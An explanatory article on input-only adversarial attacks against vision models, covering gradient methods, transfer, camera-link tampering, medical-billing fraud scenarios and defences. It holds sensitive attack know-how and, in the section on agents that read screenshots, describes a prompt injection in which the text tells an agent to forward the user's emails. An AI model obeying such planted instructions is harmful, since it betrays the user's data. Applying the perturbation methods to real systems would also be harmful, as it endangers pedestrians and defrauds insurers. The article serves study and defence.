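# Adversarial attacks that change only the input image: what sets them apart and which defences stop them

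## How a camera image becomes a decision, and why small pixel changes can alter it

A computer-vision model is a program that takes an image and outputs information about it, such as the name of the main object or the position of every pedestrian. Nearly all current models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on example images. Cars, passport gates and content filters act on these outputs, often without a person checking the image.

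An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a model fail. Some attacks alter the scene, for instance with a sticker on a road sign, and others tamper with the model itself. An input-only attack changes only the digital image on its way to the model. The change can be too faint for a person comparing the two versions to see, yet still change the model's answer. How this happens depends on the route a frame takes to the model and the arithmetic the model then performs on it.

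### From light to action

A camera above a pedestrian crossing might send its frames to a server, where a model decides whether anyone is waiting. Light from the scene passes through the lens onto the sensor, a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electric charge. A readout circuit then digitises each charge as a number, typically of 10 to 14 bits, according to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a guide to how phone cameras work. A sensor with 1920 × 1080 photodiodes and 12-bit readout produces about 2.07 million numbers from 0 to 4095.

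A photodiode cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of filters over the grid, usually with one red, one blue and two green filters in each block of four. Each position therefore records only one of the three colours. In a step called demosaicing, a chip called the image signal processor estimates the other two from neighbouring positions, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are interpolated. The same chip corrects faulty photodiodes, adjusts the colours to the lighting, reduces noise and compresses the range of tones. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw sensor data, lists rounding to 8 bits and lossy compression such as JPEG as the last steps of the conventional chain. After these steps, the frame from the crossing is 6.2 million whole numbers from 0 to 255, packed into a much smaller file.

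The network carries that file to the server, which may store it for a while. Software then decodes the file back into a grid of numbers, which differ slightly from the originals because JPEG discards detail, and shrinks the grid to the size the model requires. A common size is 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, which the software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. Shrinking leaves about one value for every 41 in the full frame, and attackers can exploit how the software picks those values. The model computes a score for "someone waiting" and another for "nobody", and the traffic lights follow the higher one.

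Cars arrange the same stages differently. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the security of camera processing in autonomous vehicles, describes a sensor that sends partly processed data to an image signal processor elsewhere in the vehicle over a serial link, often extended by coaxial cable. Most of the processing happens after the data crosses this link, and a frame may never be stored as a file. Software on the processor's side also sends exposure settings back to the sensor.

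The data path is everything between the sensor and the model, and the point of access is the place on it where an attacker can change the image. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) showed that an image signal processor can destroy an adversarial pattern, amplify it or introduce one. Its patterns fooled a classifier 92% of the time behind one processor for cars but did not affect the same classifier behind other processors. An attacker who changes the image early in the path has to plan for every later step, while one who can write directly to the final 150,528 values only has to plan for the model.

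### The classifier as a function of pixel values

A classifier is a model that chooses one label from a fixed list. Once training has fixed its weights, it is a function that takes a list x of 150,528 numbers and returns a probability for every label. It chooses the label with the highest probability.

Training and attack both use a second function, the loss L(x, y), which measures how badly the model does on image x when the correct label is y. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone increased slightly. During training, engineers compute slopes for the weights and adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps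 the weights fixed and uses the pixel slopes to adjust the image so that the loss rises. One backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 pixel slopes.

The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, and researchers usually limit its size in one of two ways. One is to limit the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm). Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use the customary limit for small test images, 8/255, which allows each value to move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A network in their study that was not trained to resist attacks classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack within that limit. The other way is to limit the total change (the L2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Some papers instead report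 the mean squared error, which is the square of the L2 norm divided by the number of values.

The per-pixel cap and the L2 cap allow very different changes to an image. Shifting every value of a 224 × 224 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12.2 and looks like a faint texture. Turning only one patch of 7 × 7 pixels from black to white gives almost the same L2 norm. Neither cap measures what a person notices. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the per-pixel cap and left better measures of visual similarity to later research.

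An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) pointed out that on a test with many similar categories, an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. The paper therefore also tried targeting the label to which the model gave the lowest probability, which produced errors such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found that targeted attacks need only modestly more change to the image than untargeted ones, and that the extra amount shrinks as image resolution rises.

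### Two ways to compute a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, needs a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x′ is the altered image and ε is the most each pixel value may change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 for up and −1 for down, so every value whose increase would raise the loss goes up by ε, and every other value goes down by ε. The steepness can be ignored because the limit applies to each value separately, so each can change by the full ε without reducing how much the others may change. A targeted attack replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

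The step does not always succeed. Kurakin and colleagues ran it on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and even the smallest limits they tried cut the model's accuracy by about half. To do better they took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Mądry and colleagues studied the same procedure under the name projected gradient descent:

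xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

The image after t steps is xₜ, and α is the step size. The projection Π brings any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit, and implementations also keep each value within the legal range for a pixel. With ε set to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, Kurakin and colleagues would take ten steps of size 1, enough to reach the limit with two left over for changing direction. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack up to 100,000 times on a single image, starting each run from a random point within the limit. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better, but a failed search never proves that no harmful perturbation exists.

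Both formulas require the gradient, which an attacker can compute from the model's architecture and weights without its training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit images and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights. Attackers who lack the architecture or weights can use other methods, such as universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that mislead a model on most images.

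### The early work, 2013–2014

By 2004, researchers had noticed that spammers could get past simple filters by adding innocent words. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online again in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade several kinds of classifier, including neural networks. They tested mostly on malicious PDF files, but they also used gradient descent to alter an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it 7. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library for such tests, reproduces the image example.

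At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the same weakness, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in the deep networks that had recently come to dominate image recognition. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would produce a chosen label, and in photographs this perturbation was hardly visible. Many of the altered images also misled networks with a different design or different training data. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are, if anything, too regular, contrary to the popular guess that they are too irregular, with odd pockets of wrong answers around every image. Their argument needs only a weighted sum.

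### The linear example

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of all n = 150,528 pixel values, where every weight is either +m or −m, and an attacker can change each value by ε. If the attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers the rest, each change adds εm to the score, for a total increase of εmn.

Random noise of the same size moves each value up or down by ε with equal probability, so most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift in the score (the standard deviation) is εm√n. The aligned change shifts the score √n times as much, or about 388 times. With m = 0.001 and ε = 8/255, the attacker shifts the score by 4.7 and the noise shifts it by roughly 0.012. Noise would have to land more than 19 standard deviations from its average to have even a twentieth of the attacker's effect, and a camera could produce noisy frames for centuries without that happening.

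Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. In general, the factor is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Weights drawn from a bell curve reduce it to about 310, and a model that used only 100 of the pixel values would reduce it to 10. The factor also only compares an attack with noise, so it does not show whether 4.7 is enough to change the label. If the scores of ordinary images grow with resolution as fast as the attack's effect does, a larger image gives the attacker no advantage.

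Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst possible change exactly. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its full range, which is plainly visible. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with computed changes on digit images of 784 pixels. Noise with a standard deviation equal to the whole pixel range left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Computed changes of about 0.06 of that range left none correct.

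To test the effect of resolution, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to several sizes and trained separate networks for each size. For one network that received JPEG-compressed pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared error that was enough to fool it on 90% of images fell from 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ at 64 × 64 pixels to 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ at 400 × 400. On the 0–255 scale, the typical change fell from 1.4 steps to 0.7. An 8-bit file stores only whole steps, so an attacker who must deliver one has to round the changes and may need a somewhat larger change.

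### Where real networks depart from the linear picture

Attacks that take repeated steps do better than those that take one, so the network's gradient must change along the way. In a linear network, the gradient would be the same everywhere and one step would work as well as fifty. Kurakin and colleagues also found evidence of nonlinearity. Accuracy under the one-step method barely changed as they raised the limit on pixel changes from small values to 32 out of 255 brightness levels, whereas in a linear model the damage to the score would have grown in proportion to the limit. Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations align less with the original gradient as they get larger, and that some successful ones even point partly against it.

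*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear account more directly. Many networks consist of a huge number of flat pieces joined at creases, so one can count the creases between an image and its altered version. On the linear account, both images should lie on the same piece. They did not, and there were more creases in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear account. The result does refute the claim that the network is linear over the distance an attack covers, but not the weaker claim that thousands of tiny coordinated changes can add up, since a surface with many creases can still climb steadily.

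Researchers still disagree about what else makes networks vulnerable to small pixel changes. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several candidates besides linearity, including the shape of the boundaries between labels and a reliance on patterns that predict the label well but are easily disturbed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute the vulnerability to the way networks represent more features than they have neurons, using overlapping directions. In toy models, they showed that changing the overlap changes robustness and that changing robustness changes the overlap. In a full-sized image network, they showed only the second effect.

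Salvatore and colleagues study the region of inputs to which a network confidently assigns a particular label. For a standard network on images of 3,072 values, that region extends in about 3,060 dimensions, while the natural images of a class vary in perhaps 20. With regions that large, every image lies close to the region for every wrong label. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, which is consistent with this explanation, but the claim that large regions make networks easier to fool rests on a simplified geometric model.

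Older theorems reached a similar conclusion from geometry alone, by assuming that each class of images spreads smoothly through the space of possible pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption and found that real classes occupy a share of the space that shrinks at least exponentially as resolution grows. Their volume estimates stop at 96 × 96 pixels and depend on tens of thousands of artificially varied copies per class. If the estimates hold, the theorems don't apply to real photographs, even though attacks on those photographs do get easier with each increase in size.

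## What an input-only attack is, and whether it is a threat class of its own

Someone who wants the model at the pedestrian crossing to miss a waiting person could disguise the person, interfere with the camera, change the frame on its way to the server or rewrite the model. Only changing the frame is an input-only attack. Three tests separate it from the others:

1. The scene in front of the camera is the same as it would have been without the attacker.
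2. The model's weights and code are the same as before the attack.
3. The image that reaches the model differs from the one that the sensor's readout would have produced after ordinary processing.

Let s be the scene, C the camera's optics and sensor, P the ordinary processing along the data path, and f the model. Without an attacker, the model outputs f(P(C(s))). In an input-only attack, it outputs f(x′), where x′ differs from P(C(s)) but s, C and f are unchanged.

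| Kind of attack | What changes | Example | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene attack | s | A sticker on a road sign | Looking at the sign |
| Sensor-signal attack | C | Light or radio waves aimed at the camera | A second sensor |
| Input-only attack | the image after readout | A device on the camera cable | A trusted copy of the readout |
| Attack on the model | f | Rewritten weights | A trusted copy of the model |

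Sensor noise makes any two exposures of a still scene slightly different, so the third test compares x′ with the readout of the same exposure, not with a later photograph. The second test requires defining where the model begins, because the software that shrinks and rescales images often ships in the same program as the network. Here the model begins at the grid of numbers the network takes in, and everything before that belongs to the data path.

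None of the tests limits the size of the change, so an attacker who replaces the whole frame passes them, as does one who shifts each pixel by a single step. Suppose someone is waiting at a crossing, and the attacker replaces the frame with yesterday's picture of the crossing empty. The model detects nobody waiting. The system has failed, even though the model's output is correct for the picture it received.

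### What "non-invasive" means

Some papers call input-only attacks non-invasive, but the word has at least three meanings, and the same attack can fit one but not another.

In work on physical attacks, "non-invasive" usually means that the attacker does not touch the target object. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) calls most physical attacks invasive because somebody has to paint the stop sign or wear the coloured shirt. It describes its own attack, OPAD, as non-invasive because OPAD projects a computed pattern onto the object. A shadow falling across a sign would also qualify.

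In hardware security, a non-invasive attack is one that leaves the chip's package closed. A standard example is measuring how much power a chip draws while it handles a secret key.

The meaning of "non-invasive" closest to this subject is that the attacker does not touch the model. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) describes its attack as "non-invasive to the DNN model" because it leaves the trained weights alone, although it changes the code that runs the model. "Input-only" avoids this ambiguity because it rules out changes to the scene, the weights and the code.

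### Hard cases

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a printed sticker on the camera lens that made a classifier mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse from most distances and angles. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) applies the idea to object detectors, using a pattern meant to hide every object of one chosen class while the detector still finds the rest. Both attacks leave the scene and the model unchanged, but they fail the third test because the sensor itself records a wrong image, which the data path then delivers faithfully. A signature added by the camera would therefore not reveal the attack.

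**A projector.** OPAD is a scene attack. The light changes how the sign looks to every camera, and to a passer-by as well.

The clearest input-only attack involving a camera uses a device on the camera cable. It requires physical access to hardware but leaves the object, the sensor and the model unchanged.

**Noise added inside the AI accelerator.** Sadi and colleagues assume that the camera is well protected and move the attack to the chip that runs the network. They store a universal perturbation in the chip's memory and place its rows between the rows of the incoming image. They then repeat each row of the filters in the network's first layer and double the step with which those filters move down the image. Filtering is linear, so for a filter F, an image I and a pattern n,

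F ∗ (I + n) = F ∗ I + F ∗ n

and the first layer outputs exactly what it would have output for a perturbed image, although no instruction ever adds the pattern to the picture. They limited the pattern to 5% of the images' maximum brightness. The same pattern changed the label of between 84.2% and 90.8% of ImageNet validation images, depending on which of four networks they tried.

To the later layers, this is the same as an input-only attack. But the method works only if the attacker alters the machine code of the filtering function, which Sadi and colleagues did with root access, so it fails the second test. A defender could find the change by checking the running code. Authenticating the camera's image would not help, since the image arrives intact, and checking only the weights would find nothing wrong.

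An owner who uploads a doctored photograph breaks into no system, but the attack still passes all three tests if the original photograph showed a genuine scene. O'Reilly's *Physical-World Attacks* distinguishes mainly between systems that receive digital content, such as uploads to a social media site, and systems that take their input directly from a sensor. Pictures drawn from scratch fit less well because they have no original readout for the third test to compare them with. It makes sense to include them anyway, since the attacker controls only the input, but a defence that relies on recovering the original cannot work on them.

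Some AI agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Suppose a screenshot contains a line of text telling the agent to forward the user's emails, and the agent obeys. If the text was on the web page itself, the page is the scene, and the attack resembles holding up a sign in front of a camera. If the attacker added the text to the image file after the capture, it is an input-only attack. In both cases the model reads the text correctly but should not obey it, so a filter that removes faint noise would leave the instruction legible.

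### Where existing taxonomies put it

The March 2025 taxonomy from NIST has no entry for input-only attacks, but one can define them using the attacker capabilities it lists. For models that classify or predict, there are six: control of the training data; control of the model's parameters; control of the source code; control of the "testing data", meaning what the model receives once it is in use; the ability to send queries; and "label limit", which concerns whether attackers can choose the labels of training examples. An input-only attacker controls testing data but neither the model nor the source code. The attack by Sadi and colleagues also needs source-code control, which in the taxonomy includes changes to third-party libraries.

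NIST calls the usual result of an input-only attack evasion, meaning that the attacker modifies a sample so that the model gets it wrong. The two categories only partly overlap. NIST describes evasion samples as similar to the originals, which excludes a frame replaced with a different one. Its evasion category also includes printed spectacle frames and stickers on road signs, which are scene attacks. An image designed to make a model run slowly or waste power would be input-only, but NIST lists it under attacks on availability. NIST's index places evasion under predictive AI and prompt injection (smuggling instructions into a model's input) under generative AI, so doctored photographs and doctored screenshots are in different halves of the document.

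The taxonomy leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. The literature relevant to tampering with a camera cable is therefore split between work on breaking into the link and work on what the altered pixels do to the model.

Many surveys use a simpler split between digital and physical attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classes attacks that perturb pixel values as digital and attacks that manipulate real-world signals as physical. It counts the interception of camera data as digital, which agrees with the three tests, but it also counts as digital an adversarial patch that its designers printed on cardboard and carried in front of a camera. "Digital" is ambiguous because it can describe where the attacker computes the pattern or where the pattern enters the system, and only the point of entry shows a defender what to protect.

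### The argument for a separate class

The case for treating input-only attacks as a class of their own has three premises and a conclusion:

- Some attackers can write to the image and to nothing else.
- They control exact pixel values, whatever the angle, distance or quality of printing.
- Inspecting the scene and checking the model's files both find nothing.
- Therefore stopping them takes other defences.

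People who upload pictures can change the input image and nothing else. *Projecting Trouble* (Nichols and Jasper, 2018) adds the case of an attacker who intercepts images on their way to an online recognition service, though it describes the need for such access as a serious limitation of digital attacks.

Tampering with a camera's feed is more contentious. In *Perception Deception* (2018), Zhong and Jia, who worked on security at Baidu, described an ongoing debate over whether anyone could do this to a car in practice. They chose to alter the object being filmed, which they thought more practical. But the hardware is poorly protected against someone with physical access. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that standard CSI-2, the usual link between an image sensor and its processor, carries pixels without encryption or authentication. Shops sell adapters that convert HDMI to CSI-2, and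 an attacker could use one to feed in fabricated video that the device would accept as its own camera's. Researchers have also altered frames in transit with a small computer on a camera's USB cable.

Getting access to the link between a camera and the model is harder than using it to alter images. Someone with ten minutes alone with a car's camera wiring may well be able to reach the brakes too. So the premise that an attacker can change only the input holds for uploads, but for cameras it depends on how exposed the cable is compared with the rest of the system.

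**How much is exact control worth?** OPAD shows what a scene attacker has to give up. If p is the pattern that the computer sends to the projector, the camera sees

g = V · M(p) + b

where M is the projector's own distortion of brightness, V describes how the surface mixes and reflects the colours, and b is the background light. Gnanasambandam and colleagues measure these in advance and then search only among the images g that some physically possible p could produce. Without the correction, the pattern arrives too weak and the classifier still gives the right answer. With it, a 3,600-lumen projector made a classifier read a metal stop sign as a speed limit of 30.

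The attack is difficult on some objects, such as a bright red shirt, because its red values are already near the maximum, and an apple, because it is shiny. Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that they cannot make the attack unnoticeable in general, because the minimum change depends on the optics as well as the classifier. On four objects, including a mug that the classifier labelled a whiskey jug, the captured image changed by an average of 3.2 to 5.8 brightness levels out of 255. The digital attacks on pictures of vegetable seeds needed changes of about 0.7 to 1.4 levels, but they used different networks and images.

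Nichols and Jasper list further limits: light can only be added, and the camera adjusts its colour balance in response. When they projected a square whose position and colour an optimiser had chosen, the average probability that the model gave to a toy cat fell from 0.990 to 0.023. Plain white light reduced it even more, to 0.009, which shows why such experiments need a control.

An attacker who writes directly to the pixels has none of these problems, but the advantage is easy to overstate. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern they had optimised over many simulated and real variations of the view. A classifier gave the wrong label they wanted in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. A poster on the same work,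 *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, concludes that an attacker's lack of control over exact pixel values is not enough to protect a classifier.

Exact control also depends on where the attacker has access, because an image signal processor can destroy a pattern that enters before it. Exact control lets the attacker make a smaller change and avoid calibrating for each object, but attacks are also possible without it.

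Examining the road sign and verifying the model's weights won't reveal an input-only attack, but these inspections also miss attacks outside the class, such as a sticker on the lens or altered code in the accelerator. Comparing what the sensor read out with what the model received does single out input-only attacks, because the two differ by more than ordinary processing only when the input itself was changed in between.

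Input-only attacks are a separate class for deciding where to put protection. Cleaning road signs and verifying model files do nothing against them, while protecting the image between sensor and model can stop them but does nothing against a sticker. However, they exploit the same weakness in the model as stickers and projectors do. Gnanasambandam and colleagues built their stop-sign pattern on the repeated-step attack of Mądry and colleagues, a method designed for digital images. Training that makes a model less sensitive to its input could in principle help against any of these attacks, so there is little reason to treat input-only attacks as a separate kind of model failure.

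### Why should the attacker be subtle?

Most research on defences assumes that the attacker makes a small change to a given image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked who would be bound by such a rule. They sorted attackers by their action space, meaning what an attacker may submit:

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
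| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no person could detect | None they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look real to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching |
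| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content | An advertisement sent as image spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer and colleagues found no real product or service whose attackers needed to be undetectable, although a less noticeable attack would often be useful, perhaps because it would go undiscovered for longer. People watching a pirated boxing match, for example, are on the attacker's side and will put up with odd cropping or a thick border. A spammer designs the whole image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had adopted rules close to those in the first row, using a cap on the size of the change as a stand-in for what people can see. But shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, even though it is a large change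 for most images by any of the usual measures.

They also compared small perturbations with an attacker's other options. The usual example in the literature was making cars miss a stop sign, but an attacker can do that by putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. Either method works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker could even change nothing and wait for an image that the model gets wrong, which they call the test set attack. Many defences make this attack easier because they make the model err more often on ordinary images.

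To show what happens when an attacker ignores the cap, they tested Mądry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its own rules. They changed only background pixels, without limit, so every digit stayed readable. The defended model misclassified every altered image. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle also worked well. This required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

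Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors and co-inventor of the fast gradient sign method, disagreed with part of this. In a separate subsection, he argued that the share of images a model gets wrong matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat the errors. The images his method produces are a vanishingly small share of all possible images, yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability.

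The critique concerns the perturbation budget, which isn't part of the definition of an input-only attack, so it doesn't undermine treating these attacks as a threat class. It is a reason to test defences against more than faint noise, since an attacker who controls an upload or a cable can usually make larger changes when faint ones fail.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, judge that the critique still partly holds, and they offer a way to state the constraint without assuming a pixel cap. They borrow the idea of a distinguisher from cryptography: a function D that looks at an image and outputs 1 if it judges the image adversarial and 0 if not. With A the set of adversarial images and B the set of benign ones, the measure of detectability is

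ζ = | Pr[D(x) = 1 for x from A] − Pr[D(x) = 1 for x from B] |

If a claims reviewer flags 6% of altered images and 2% of unaltered ones, ζ is 0.04, the difference between the two rates. If ζ is zero, the reviewer's flags don't help distinguish altered images from unaltered ones. D, the checker, can be a person or any checking system that people could build, so how subtle the attacker has to be depends on what D is. At an unattended gate that nobody audits, there is no D, so the attacker has no reason to be subtle.

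### Replacing the frame, or taking over the machine

A security engineer may object that anyone who can write to the video stream has better options than adding faint noise. An attacker could replace the frame with any picture or, with a little more access, take over the computer and change the model's answer directly. On this view an input-only attack is ordinary data tampering, which engineers have known how to detect for decades.

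Some attacks assume so much control of the machine that the attacker would not need to change the input. Someone with the root access that Sadi and colleagues assume could overwrite the network's output. They add noise instead because it requires no knowledge of the network's design and evades detectors that look for noise at the image source. These are reasons to keep the attack hidden, but a false output could also go undetected.

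The objection is weaker when the attacker has no access to the operating system. A device on the cable can change every pixel but cannot run code on the computer that receives them, and someone who uploads an image normally has no account on the server that analyses it.

Both of them can still replace the picture, so the comparison with a replaced frame matters more. For a fixed camera in an empty corridor, replacement is probably the better attack, because a looped recording of the corridor needs no mathematics and also fools human guards. In a moving car, recorded footage would stop matching the road within seconds, and a convincing live forgery would have to follow every turn. A universal perturbation can stay the same from frame to frame, and applying it takes one addition per pixel value. The rest of the picture still matches the road, so the car can keep following its lane while it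 misses a pedestrian.

An attacker is also limited in how they can change an image if a person will look at it. Someone uploading a banned picture has to keep it recognisable, so replacing it with a different picture would defeat the purpose.

The engineer is right that altering an image in transit is ordinary tampering. A message authentication code, a short tag computed from the data with a secret key, would detect a single altered pixel as reliably as a replaced frame, and its designer need not know anything about neural networks. The method fails for uploads because the attacker is the authorised sender, so a valid tag would prove only that the dishonest customer sent the file. Adversarial perturbations also weaken human spot checks, because a reviewer can look at the altered image and see nothing wrong.

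### Billing fraud with medical images

Health insurance is probably the best example of a system whose attackers would want a small, hidden change. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) attacked medical classifiers in three clinical fields and had high success rates in both white-box and black-box settings. They argued that medicine might be unusually exposed because so much money depends on a diagnosis. According to Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), the aim was to persuade researchers who study adversarial attacks to consider threats to healthcare. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) followed with a policy article in *Science*, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*.

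*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such attacks in eye medicine, retells the central example. Official guidelines often require an insurer to pay for a procedure once a case meets certain criteria. Suppose one criterion is a model's reading of a retinal photograph, and a clinic alters the photograph so that the model classifies it as diseased. The patient's eye is unchanged, and so is the insurer's model, which the clinic cannot access. The image differs from the one the camera produced, so the attack passes all three tests.

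The other premises are also well supported. Medical imaging is highly standardised, and the clinic submits a file, so the perturbation doesn't have to still work after a change of lighting or position. Many medical models also share a basic architecture, which makes it easier to prepare an attack on one and use it on another.

Gilmer and colleagues had already considered a similar fraud, in which a perturbed cheque makes a bank's reader see a larger amount. They found the example unconvincing because cheque fraud exists without machine learning, and a teller who looked at the image would see the true amount and reverse the payment sooner. The clinic could be caught in the same way. A hidden change protects it from the charge of forgery, but a doctor who reviews the claim would see a healthy retina next to a report of disease.

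One answer, from Finlayson's argument, is that the truth in medicine is often unclear. Two honest specialists may disagree about a borderline case, so a disagreement between a specialist and a model proves nothing. Borderline cases are also likely to need the smallest change to the image to alter the model's output. This answer is weaker when an independent test can settle the matter. *The Threat of Adversarial Attack* describes hypothetical fraudsters who alter CT scans so that a model finds COVID-19 in patients who do not have it, but an insurer could ask for a laboratory result.

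All of this was a forecast, and in March 2019 the Berkman Klein Center (2019) at Harvard, two of whose members had co-written the *Science* article, noted that adversarial examples had yet to have a significant impact outside research. A dishonest clinic also has the cruder option of submitting a scan from another patient who really is ill, which would get past both the model and the reviewing doctor. A perturbed scan works better only if the insurer compares each scan with the patient's earlier ones or searches its files for duplicates, because then the scan has to show the patient's own eye.

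## How attackers compute the altered pixels with full, partial or no knowledge of the model

A clinic that wants to alter a retinal photograph has to work out which pixels to change, probably without access to the insurer's model. Attackers who have the model's weights can compute the gradient directly. Others can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one, or estimate the gradient from the real model's outputs.

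### With the model's weights

Attackers can have full knowledge of a model, since many companies build products on models whose weights anyone can download. For military systems, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, list insiders, theft and reverse engineering of hardware as ways to get the weights. They also point out that an attacker needs the model only to compute a pattern, and can use the pattern later with access to just the camera or its output stream.

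Projected gradient descent works on any model whose training loss the attacker can compute, including object detectors. A detector proposes many boxes and estimates whether each one contains an object, where its edges are and what the object is. The training loss adds up the errors in all three estimates. In *TOG* (2020), Chow, Liu and colleagues used this loss to choose how the detector fails. Changing the pixels to lower the loss for an empty list of objects makes the detector miss objects that are there. Lowering the loss for the right boxes with wrong labels made it label a stop sign as an umbrella. Raising the loss for the detector's own correct answer makes it report many objects that don't exist.

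The attacks took ten steps and changed each pixel value by at most about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Detection quality is usually measured by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects, misplaces them or reports ones that aren't there. The vanishing attack cut it from 83.4 to 0.3 for YOLOv3, a popular fast detector.

### Substitute models, and why perturbations transfer

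An attacker without the weights can train or download a model that does a similar job, compute an image that fools it, and send that image to the real target. If the image fools the target too, researchers call this transfer. The attacker doesn't need to query the target to compute the image.

An attack can transfer even when the gradients of the substitute and target models are only weakly aligned. When the attacker moves along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For an image of 150,528 values, random noise typically has a cosine of about 1/388 with the target's gradient. If the substitute's gradient has a cosine of only 0.05 with the target's, the perturbation has about 19 times the effect of noise with the same L2 norm. This holds only over distances where the target's gradient stays roughly constant.

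The gradients agree at all because networks trained on similar images for similar tasks learn similar functions from pixels to labels. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, analyse an extreme case, in which two networks compute exactly the same function but represent the image differently inside:

f(x) = w · φ(x)  and  f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

Here φ turns the image into a list of H internal values, w weights those values to give a score, and Q is an invertible matrix that mixes the values. Q cancels out, so a perturbation of the pixels changes both networks' scores by the same amount. If the attacker instead adds a perturbation δ to the internal values, the first score changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation, the second score is as likely to move against the attacker's aim as towards it, and the typical effect shrinks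 in proportion to 1/√H.

One experiment compared changes to the pixels with changes to an inner layer, using ten image classifiers that shared a design and training set and differed only in their random seed. Patterns added to the pixels fooled new classifiers about as often as the classifiers they were computed on, or slightly less often. Patterns added to an inner layer mostly failed on new classifiers. Such similar classifiers are about the easiest case for transfer, so the experiment is better evidence for the difference between pixels and internal values than for how well an attack would work on an unfamiliar model.

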